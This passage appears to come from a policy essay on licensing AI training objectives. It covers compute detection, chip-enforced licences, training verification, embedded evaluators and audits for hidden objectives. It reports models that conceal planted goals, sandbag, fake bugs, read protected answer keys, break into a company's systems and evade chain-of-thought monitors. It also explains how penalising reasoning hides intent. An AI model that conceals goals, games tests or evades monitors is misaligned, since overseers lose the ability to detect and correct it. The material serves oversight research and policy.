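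The interpreting model, though, is a descendant of Hibbard's classifier. It has learned from examples what words like "care" and "harm" cover, and in new cases it may apply those words in ways the people who wrote them would reject. Russell warned in his testimony that when a model ranks its own answers against written principles, nothing guarantees that its rankings are comparable to people's. If developers then train another model to score well with the interpreter, that model may learn to exploit the interpreter's mistakes.

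An inspector could check the text for conflicts it leaves unresolved. She could also give the interpreter and a panel of people the same unfamiliar cases and compare their answers. The pass mark would have to allow for disagreement among people, since even OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about which answer was better. Agreement of 95 per cent with one panel might show only that the developer had trained the model to please that panel.

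Some cases have no answer to compare with. Yudkowsky gives the example of life support, which raised questions about killing that nobody had to consider in ancient Greece. No collection of ancient examples, however large, would have settled whether switching off a machine that keeps a patient breathing is murder, so people had to argue about it. An authority could require the text to say which kinds of case the model must refer to a person, and an inspector could check whether the model does so. But the model would have to recognise that a case was new, and it would have learned to do that from old examples too.

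## Inspecting developers, training runs and hardware

An authority that has approved an objective must still find developers who never applied for a licence and check that licensed developers trained their models on the objective they declared. These tasks need different evidence. An electricity bill may reveal a hidden data centre, but it cannot show which reward a licensed company used.

### Finding a hidden training run

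Suppose a company without a licence wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days. An H100 chip, rated at 10^15 operations a second, might average 40 per cent of that speed over a long run, so the company would need about 29,000 of them. Each draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. The total would be about 40 megawatts, enough to power about 30,000 American homes.

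A project of that size leaves traces. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so an authority could start with sales records. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. According to the chapter, checking a legal limit would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. Power companies know who has asked for 40 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. Hibbard also counted on informers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests financial intelligence, espionage and rewards for whistleblowers.

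A patient company would be much harder to catch. If it needed only 10^25 operations and could wait 1,000 days, about 290 chips would be enough. They would draw some 400 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. The model would probably be out of date by the time the company finished it, which makes it less worrying but not harmless. An authority that could expect to notice large, hurried projects would still need luck or an informer to find one this small and slow.

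An undeclared job may be easiest to hide in a data centre that officials already know about. A licensed developer could run it between two declared jobs, and nothing unusual would show up in the site's power use or in satellite images. To catch it, the authority would need records of how the owner used the chips.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Hibbard took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. A government first declares to the agency what nuclear material the country holds and where. Inspectors then compare each plant's books with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They call any discrepancy "material unaccounted for". A discrepancy approaching 8 kilograms of plutonium is serious because the agency assumes that much could be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors return on a schedule. In countries that have accepted stricter rules, they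 can also visit undeclared sites at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

An AI authority could copy much of this. Suppose the owner of a data centre declares 10,000 chips, which could provide 300,000 chip-days of work over 30 days. The owner records 220,000 chip-days on declared jobs and 50,000 idle or under repair, leaving 30,000 unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, that is about 10^24 operations, too few to train a leading model from scratch but plenty to retrain one with a different reward. The inspectors would then visit, count the chips and ask about the gap.

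Accounting works for chips because a chip can be in only one place, but it does not work for trained models. Copying a model leaves the original untouched, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would for stolen plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Counting every chip in the country would not recover a copied model, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did.

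The amount of computation that matters also changes. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, but programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation required fell by half every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. Keep the Future Human accepts that limits on computation will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and that better algorithms may make the limits too loose or irrelevant.

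Unlike the IAEA, an authority that licenses objectives also has to check what conduct training rewards. Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal by measuring quantities, but two training runs may use the same number of chips for the same number of days and reward quite different conduct.

### Licences built into chips

Petrie and colleagues propose a chip that enforces some rules itself. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, monitor the data and instructions passing in and out, and be able to stop the chip. If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the secret information inside. The circuit could also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

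One possible rule is that the chip will do very large jobs only while its owner holds a current licence. The authority would create a pair of linked numbers, called keys. It would keep one, the private key, secret, and the manufacturer would store the other, the public key, in every guarantee processor. To grant a licence, the authority would write a short message such as "Chip 48,213 may join training runs above 10^25 operations until 31 March" and use the private key to calculate a signature for it. The guarantee processor would use the public key to check that the signature matched the message. If the owner changed March to April, the signature would no longer match, and nobody could calculate a new one without the private key.

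After 31 March, the chip would refuse large jobs until a new licence arrived. The authority could stop the chip by not signing another licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command. The guarantee processor would need a clock that the owner could not turn back.

A licence could instead cover a fixed number of operations, which the guarantee processor would count. Keep the Future Human calls this metering. An H100 running at full speed would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 12 days, so a developer would have to keep reapplying during a long training run.

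A government that alone held the private key could shut down the data centres of a foreign rival or a domestic critic, and a thief who stole the key could issue licences to anyone. Petrie and colleagues describe arrangements that range from letting a chip's owner set its rules to requiring the agreement of several states. If five countries each held a key and the chip needed three signatures, no country could grant or block a licence alone, but any three could shut down the other two by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible rule, which could keep hospitals and weather services running during such a dispute.

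The guarantee processor could check that the training program was the one the authority had approved, but it could not determine whether the objective was good. Petrie and colleagues admit that the processor can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses only if the computations differ. A program that searches for security flaws looks the same whether its owner means to repair or exploit them. Similarly, a training program adds up numbers whether it rewards useful answers or long conversations.

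Much of this technology still needs work. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected very strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras. Keep the Future Human, however, claims that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. Both could be right, since a first version would have to resist a company's engineers, while a version used to enforce a treaty would have to resist a government's.

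Older chips would have no guarantee processor, and a country that makes its own chips could leave the scheme by making more without one. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theoretic model to examine when countries would stay. In the model, an agreement could hold if the other countries caught a cheating country early enough to keep its chance of winning the AI race at 75 per cent or less. The countries would also have to believe that an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and would have to value victory at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. The chips might make cheating easier to detect, but they cannot ensure that governments see the risk of catastrophe and the value of victory this way.

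### What an inspector needs to see

Suppose the authority requires the chatbot company to remove its reward for long conversations, and the company reports that it has retrained the model. An inspector would need several kinds of evidence to check this.

| Evidence | What the inspector could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Whether a reward for long conversations is still in the sum | Whether the company ran this version |
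| Reward models and the comparisons behind them | Whether raters preferred answers that kept people talking | Preferences that a sample of the comparisons does not reveal |
| Task graders, the programs that mark answers | What earns a point in mathematics, coding and similar tasks | Anything the other rewards encourage |
| Logs | Which jobs ran, and what reward each answer received | Jobs that someone left out of the logs |
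| Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training | When the model began to prolong conversations | Why it began |
| Interviews with staff | Experiments and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |

An inspector who can only send the finished model questions has none of this evidence. She could find that the chatbot still ends every answer with a question, but she could not tell whether the company had kept the reward, or had removed it and left the old habit in place. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the general case when most outside auditors could only send queries. It argued that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it, and see the developer's code, data and documents.

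Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may be dangerous before it is finished. A test just before release could not have caught the problem with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research also argues that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

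Access has grown since Casper and colleagues wrote. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents and written answers, and METR interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a report from February 2026, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this material to check Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic still chose most of the evidence.

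### Proving which training took place

Inspectors can trust logs and code only as much as they trust the company that supplies them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them that relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

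In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a full record of each run, including the code, the training data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden one, so the scheme also helps inspectors detect undeclared runs in known data centres.

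The inspectors then test whether the record is true. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the later one. The result may not match exactly, because large groups of chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The inspectors therefore have to allow a small difference, and a clever developer might hide something in it.

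Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 10. If inspectors repeat 100 segments at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. If they repeat 300, the chance rises to 97 per cent. But if the developer has falsified only one segment, repeating 100 gives them a 10 per cent chance of picking it.

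That is a serious weakness when checking objectives, because a short stage can matter greatly. DeepSeek, for example, used its reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage. Inspectors should therefore repeat more of the late stages, where developers shape a model's conduct, and sample the long prediction stage more lightly.

Reinforcement learning also allows a check that takes less computation. The inspector can take several thousand answers from the chatbot company's logs and score them again with the approved reward program. If an answer's score is 0.83 in the log but 0.71 under the approved program, something else added 0.12. If the extra points rise with the length of the conversation, she has found the reward that the company said it had removed. She would still have to repeat a few training steps to confirm that the company had trained the model on the rewards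 in the log.

Attested training would avoid most of the repetition. Keep the Future Human defines it as training that produces a cryptographic proof that particular code, data and an amount of computation went into the model. A guarantee processor could sign such a statement during the run, and inspectors would then rely on the chip's security.

Either method would show that the declared process produced a particular file of parameters. The inspector must then check that the company is serving that same file to customers. A dishonest company could move the forbidden preference into the data. If it trained the chatbot only on example conversations that had lasted an hour, the code and rewards would pass inspection, so the inspector would have to ask how the company chose the examples. Even with perfect proof of how the model was trained, she would not know what goal it had learned.

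### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same promise that day, saying evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent outside assessment.

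Anthropic acted first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began at the lowest of three levels of access, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

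In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, which an outsider with only the public report could not have done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning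 threshold.

OpenAI took until 16 November to announce its first agreements, with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will examine the inside of models during training.

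Apollo Research's assignment is the closest thing so far to inspecting an objective. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will get relevant code and datasets, see the results of reinforcement learning runs with the rewards, and be able to query checkpoints. That covers much of what an inspector would need to check the chatbot company, but OpenAI has agreed to provide this access only for particular claims, models and periods.

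Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but agreed that the terms do not meet the pledge. His judgement seems fair, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have an employee's usual access.

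Inspectors also need time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation spent six days in total at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. One of the three wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A licensing authority that wanted to inspect every large training run would need far more people or much better tools.

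None of these evaluators can stop a model, and the companies can end the arrangements. But the arrangements have shown that a competitive company can let outsiders see internal training information and keep operating, which is useful evidence for a law requiring such access.

### Secrets, security and independence

Inspectors need to see a company's training methods, which companies guard because rivals could copy them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive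 and might help others speed up too.

His argument concerns what the public sees. A licensing authority could accept it and still insist on seeing everything itself, as a tax inspector sees accounts that competitors do not. Withholding information from the inspector damages a licence more than withholding it from the public. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, and nobody can repeat a segment of training without knowing the architecture. One solution would be to run the check on a sealed machine at the company. The machine would tell the inspector only whether the results matched. Petrie and colleagues want chips to support tests of this kind, which don't require the company to reveal its model or the inspector to reveal her questions.

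Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee in an interview unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that the company declined to confirm it. That may be tolerable in a voluntary study, but under a licensing scheme, employees have to be able to tell the authority directly if the approved reward was not the one in use. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but the authority should learn about it immediately.

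Inspectors are themselves a security risk, because each copy of a model that leaves the company is another that can be stolen. An authority that collected the weights of all licensed models in one building would be an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed the organisation's public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. It would be safer for inspectors to run their tests at the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment.

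Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. Even METR works at these companies by invitation, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. An authority could reduce that pressure by charging every licensed developer a fee and choosing the inspectors itself.

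### When a changed model needs a new licence

Suppose an authority has licensed a general language model. The authority approved a training process that rewarded helpful, truthful answers, and allowed the model to use web search but no other tools. A company that manages 5,000 rented flats wants to use the model to collect rent, and makes three changes.

It fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every tenant who pays within a week of receiving a message. It gives the model tools to send emails and take money from tenants' accounts. It also writes a system prompt that tells the model to call itself the accounts team, to be firm, and to refer disputes to a manager.

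The fine-tuning should trigger a new licence review because it changes the objective. A model rewarded for quick payment may learn to frighten people, and the approved reward for truthful answers no longer offsets that incentive. If the company had only trained the model on more examples of polite letters about rent, under the approved objective, a report and a few repeat tests would probably be enough.

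The tools change what the model can do without changing its parameters or reward. OpenAI similarly says of testing that an agent's performance depends on the tools and other software around it as well as on the model. The authority does not need to examine the training again, but it should reconsider the permission to deploy, since a model that could only write a threatening letter can now send it and empty the bank account. Limiting each withdrawal and requiring a person to approve large ones might resolve this quickly.

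In this case, a change to the system prompt should not reopen the licence unless it gives the model a new aim. Companies often rewrite their prompts, and an authority that reviewed every version would have little time for other work. The company could keep each version on file and rerun the approved tests with each new one. But if it changed the prompt to "collect as much as possible this month, whatever the tenant says", it would be asking for conduct that the authority never approved, and it should have to apply again.

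The inspector should test the finished rent collector with all three changes in place. The model's new habit of pressing for payment might only be rude in a chat window, and the original model might be safe with the power to take money, but a model with both could take money a tenant needs for food. Medical device manufacturers can get some future changes approved in advance, and the letting company could do the same for new prompts, extra examples and lower withdrawal limits.

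All this depends on someone reporting the changes. If the original developer runs the model on its own computers, it can see that a customer has uploaded a new reward or connected a payment system, and the law could require the developer to tell the authority. But if the developer has published the weights, the letting company can retrain its copy in private. A small retraining job of 10^21 operations would take eight H100s less than four days and use far too little electricity for anyone to notice on a bill. Before licensing the release of a model's weights, an authority would therefore have to consider what unreported changes could turn the model into.

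## Finding out what a trained system pursues

Suppose the chatbot company has removed its reward for long conversations and passed every check on its training. The model may still have learned to keep people talking, so the inspector has to examine the finished model.

To practise finding out what a trained system pursues, one group of researchers trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another group, which does not know the goal, tries to find it.

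### A search for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They wrote documents presenting these flaws as research findings and trained a language model on the documents. Then they trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It began to exploit others too, which it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim.

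Four teams that knew none of this searched the model for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, looked for meaningful patterns inside the model, and used prompts designed to bypass its training in concealment. One such prompt has the model write the user's lines, which it can do because chat models learn from conversations with two speakers. Those lines may reveal something the model has learned to hide when it writes as itself.

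The result is encouraging for an authority that can demand full access, but discouraging for outsiders who cannot. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors of unreleased models could generally do no more than the fourth team. But one team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, so anyone who found them was close to the answer. A company whose model has picked up a goal by accident will not have such documents.

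All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have wrongly reported one in a model that had none.

### Automated auditors

Experts are scarce, and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that play it instead. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new model.

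*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. Half the models were trained on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. The models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51 per cent of answers to test prompts before any training to conceal it, and in about 2 per cent after the stronger of two kinds of concealment training.

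An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a helper model to write many fragments of text, which the examined model then continued outside the usual chat format.

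Success rates varied widely around this average. The best tool succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from examples and had the stronger concealment training, the average across all tools was 22 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. An inspector doesn't know which of these groups a real model resembles.

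She could probably find a chatbot's habit of prolonging conversations. Just by chatting, the investigator reliably found the one behaviour of the 14 that involved secretly trying to make users emotionally attached, because it appears in ordinary answers. A model that praised only one company's researchers was much harder to catch until the investigator learned which users to imitate. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better.

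### False alarms

AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor reports a hidden goal in a model that has none, because every model in it has a hidden behavior and the investigator must always list its suspicions. It therefore cannot expose an auditor that avoids missing hidden goals by flagging every model. A licensing authority would need to know the rates of both missed goals and false alarms, since a false alarm could keep a safe product off the market.

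*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. The exercise concerned sandbagging rather than hidden goals. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities by doing badly on purpose. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not but had harmless oddities, such as frequent use of double negatives. A second team spent 160 working hours trying to tell the two kinds apart.

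The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, slightly worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models cannot give a reliable error rate.

Their rules for winning would make a good starting point for an authority. The second team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was guilty and no more than 50 per cent confident that any innocent model was. A referee also had to find its evidence reasonably clear. Under such rules, an inspector couldn't win by suspecting every model.

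A newer method gives better results but shows another source of false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) copied 14 of the AuditBench models by training an ordinary model on their answers to everyday questions. The copies learned the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Under the most direct questioning, the originals admitted their behaviour in 22 per cent of answers on average, and the copies in 65 per cent at their peak. An AI auditor shown three random answers named at least the topic of the behaviour in 78 per cent of trials with the copies and 38 per cent with the originals.

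Prasanna and colleagues also copied a model with no planted behaviour. The copy hardly ever admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours. But in 16.5 per cent of answers it seemed to admit to the behaviour about emotional attachment, because a model pressed to name its goal often makes up a goal about keeping users engaged.

Suppose the inspector makes a copy of the chatbot, and 15 out of 100 answers state that its purpose is to keep people talking. This would not prove that the chatbot has that goal, because a model without it could give the same result. In the experiment, when the original model did have the goal, every answer from its copy stated it. The method worked less well on originals with the stronger concealment training. It also worked less well when the copy started from a different base model, so an inspector would need an early version of the company's own model.

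Even an accurate record of bad conduct may leave the motive unclear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that gave a model chances to weaken controls on itself when its task did not require this. In one case the model broke a rule by reading a protected answer key after it had already worked out the answers, and the key did not change what it submitted. The model might have been seeking a high score or merely checking its work.

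### Why planted objectives may be easier to find

Researchers plant an objective in a model by training it on a narrow set of material, which can leave traces that ordinary training does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text, before and after such training. The comparison reveals the planted subject even on random, unrelated web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference corresponds to words about cooking.

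The paper tested 33 models. An AI investigator that could see the differences was more than twice as good as one that could only chat with the models at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times as good at identifying details. But mixing ordinary text into the training material removed most of the effect. Real developers train on extremely varied material, so an inspector should not expect such clear traces.

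A natural goal is also harder to recognise as a goal. The experimenters knew which goal they had planted, so they could check the auditors' answers. If an inspector reports that a commercial model tends to agree with people, there is no known answer to check this against, and the tendency could be a deep aim, a habit of speech or a side effect of training in politeness. The inspector also cannot know whether she has found all of the model's goals.

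A planted objective can be harder to find than a natural one, because experimenters often train their models specifically to hide things, which an honest company would not do. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had developed its own reasons for sandbagging might reveal them in its written reasoning, while their models had learned to sandbag without reasoning. A model with its own reasons might also resist investigation more cleverly. An inspector can therefore use tests on planted objectives to compare her tools, but not to estimate what share of natural goals those tools would find.

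### Reading the inside of a model

Interpretability research tries to work out what the activations mean. A single activation usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the list of activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. In one group of AuditBench models, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 when it could also see features, several of which concerned regulation and government.

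Features can also provide a correct clue that the investigator fails to follow up. Some AuditBench models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. The features correctly pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

A probe is a narrower test, in which researchers train a simple classifier to separate a model's activations on, say, honest and dishonest statements. In the sandbagging exercise, a probe correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. It also falsely flagged models that had odd habits but were not sandbagging, and the team found its results hard to interpret and trust.

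In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method that needs no examples of dishonesty. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a "lens" that translates the activations at one point in the model into a ranked list of words:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

Here h is the list of activations in one layer. J is a table, averaged over 1,000 texts, showing how a small change in h tends to affect the model's last layer at the current word and later ones. W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each word. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are those that h makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them in this conversation.

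In one audit of a commercial model, the model looked for a bug in some code, failed to find one and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. The model's own text had not mentioned deception by then.

The researchers also used the lens on the model with a planted objective from Anthropic's 2025 experiment. Even when the model was beginning to answer a neutral question, such as what 17 times 23 is, "reward" and "bias" tended to appear among the top 25 words. They never appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without that objective.

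An inspector would find this harder to repeat. The researchers already knew that the objective concerned rewards and biases, so they knew which words to count. With the chatbot, she might have to choose among "lonely", "stay", "friend" and thousands of others. She might also have no innocent version of the same model for comparison. Even the right words would not be enough to identify the goal, because a model with "reward" among its top words may be pursuing the reward or just recognising that someone will grade its answer.

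The lens also misses ideas that take more than one token to express. The representations it can read account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations beyond what chance would explain. According to the paper, a well-practised bad habit might operate automatically, without appearing in these representations.

An inspector could strengthen a reading by removing the representation and checking whether the system's conduct changes. The researchers trained one model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens began to show words such as "honest". When the researchers removed the representations of those words, most of the improvement disappeared. This kind of test shows that a representation affects conduct, which is much better evidence of an aim than the representation's presence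 alone.

### Reading what a model writes

Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An inspector can read this reasoning without special tools. If a model writes "I could fake the test result" and then fakes it, the inspector has evidence of both the plan and the act.

But the model may leave its plan out of its chain of thought. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The model's technical report, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease substantial. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the definition of monitorability used here, which is the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

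OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

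These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. On its other evaluations, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than the previous model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misconduct. The drop may reflect better behavior, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning would also raise fewer flags about a model that wrote less down. An inspector would want to know how many of the flags depended on the reasoning and how many on the actions.

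The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so more of the work can happen without any text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

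A licensing authority could impose such a standard, but it would have to be careful about what it punished. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After heavy training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. If an authority refused licences to models with alarming reasoning, developers would have a strong reason to train away the reasoning without changing the behaviour. The authority would do better to forbid developers from training on the reasoning, and inspectors could check the training code for compliance.

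### No test works on every program

All these methods can fail, and better science cannot produce a test that works on every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, proves that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do harm. Suppose one could. For any harmless program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q and then does something harmful if Q finishes. The new program does harm exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

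Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They conclude that no procedure could reliably determine in advance whether a superintelligent machine would harm people, because such a machine could run any program. They add that the same theorem rules out a reliable procedure for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. A law such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would therefore have to rely on tests that sometimes give the wrong answer.

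The theorem limits licensing less than it seems to, because it rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, and an authority only has to judge the programs that developers submit. For example, anyone can prove that the delivery program prints the shortest of the six rounds. The theorem also applies to a program's behaviour, not its text, so an inspector can always check whether the code contains the line that adds up the minutes.

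Rice's theorem also does not strictly apply to a language model with a limit on the length of its inputs and answers, because an inspector could in principle try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. This practical obstacle does not depend on Rice's theorem.

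Supporters of licensing can best reply that the authority need not accept every program. It could use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". Rice's theorem allows such a checker as long as it sometimes answers "don't know", and the authority could refuse a licence in those cases. The authority would turn away some safe programs, but developers could avoid this by writing programs in a form that the checker can prove safe.

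### Programs built for proof

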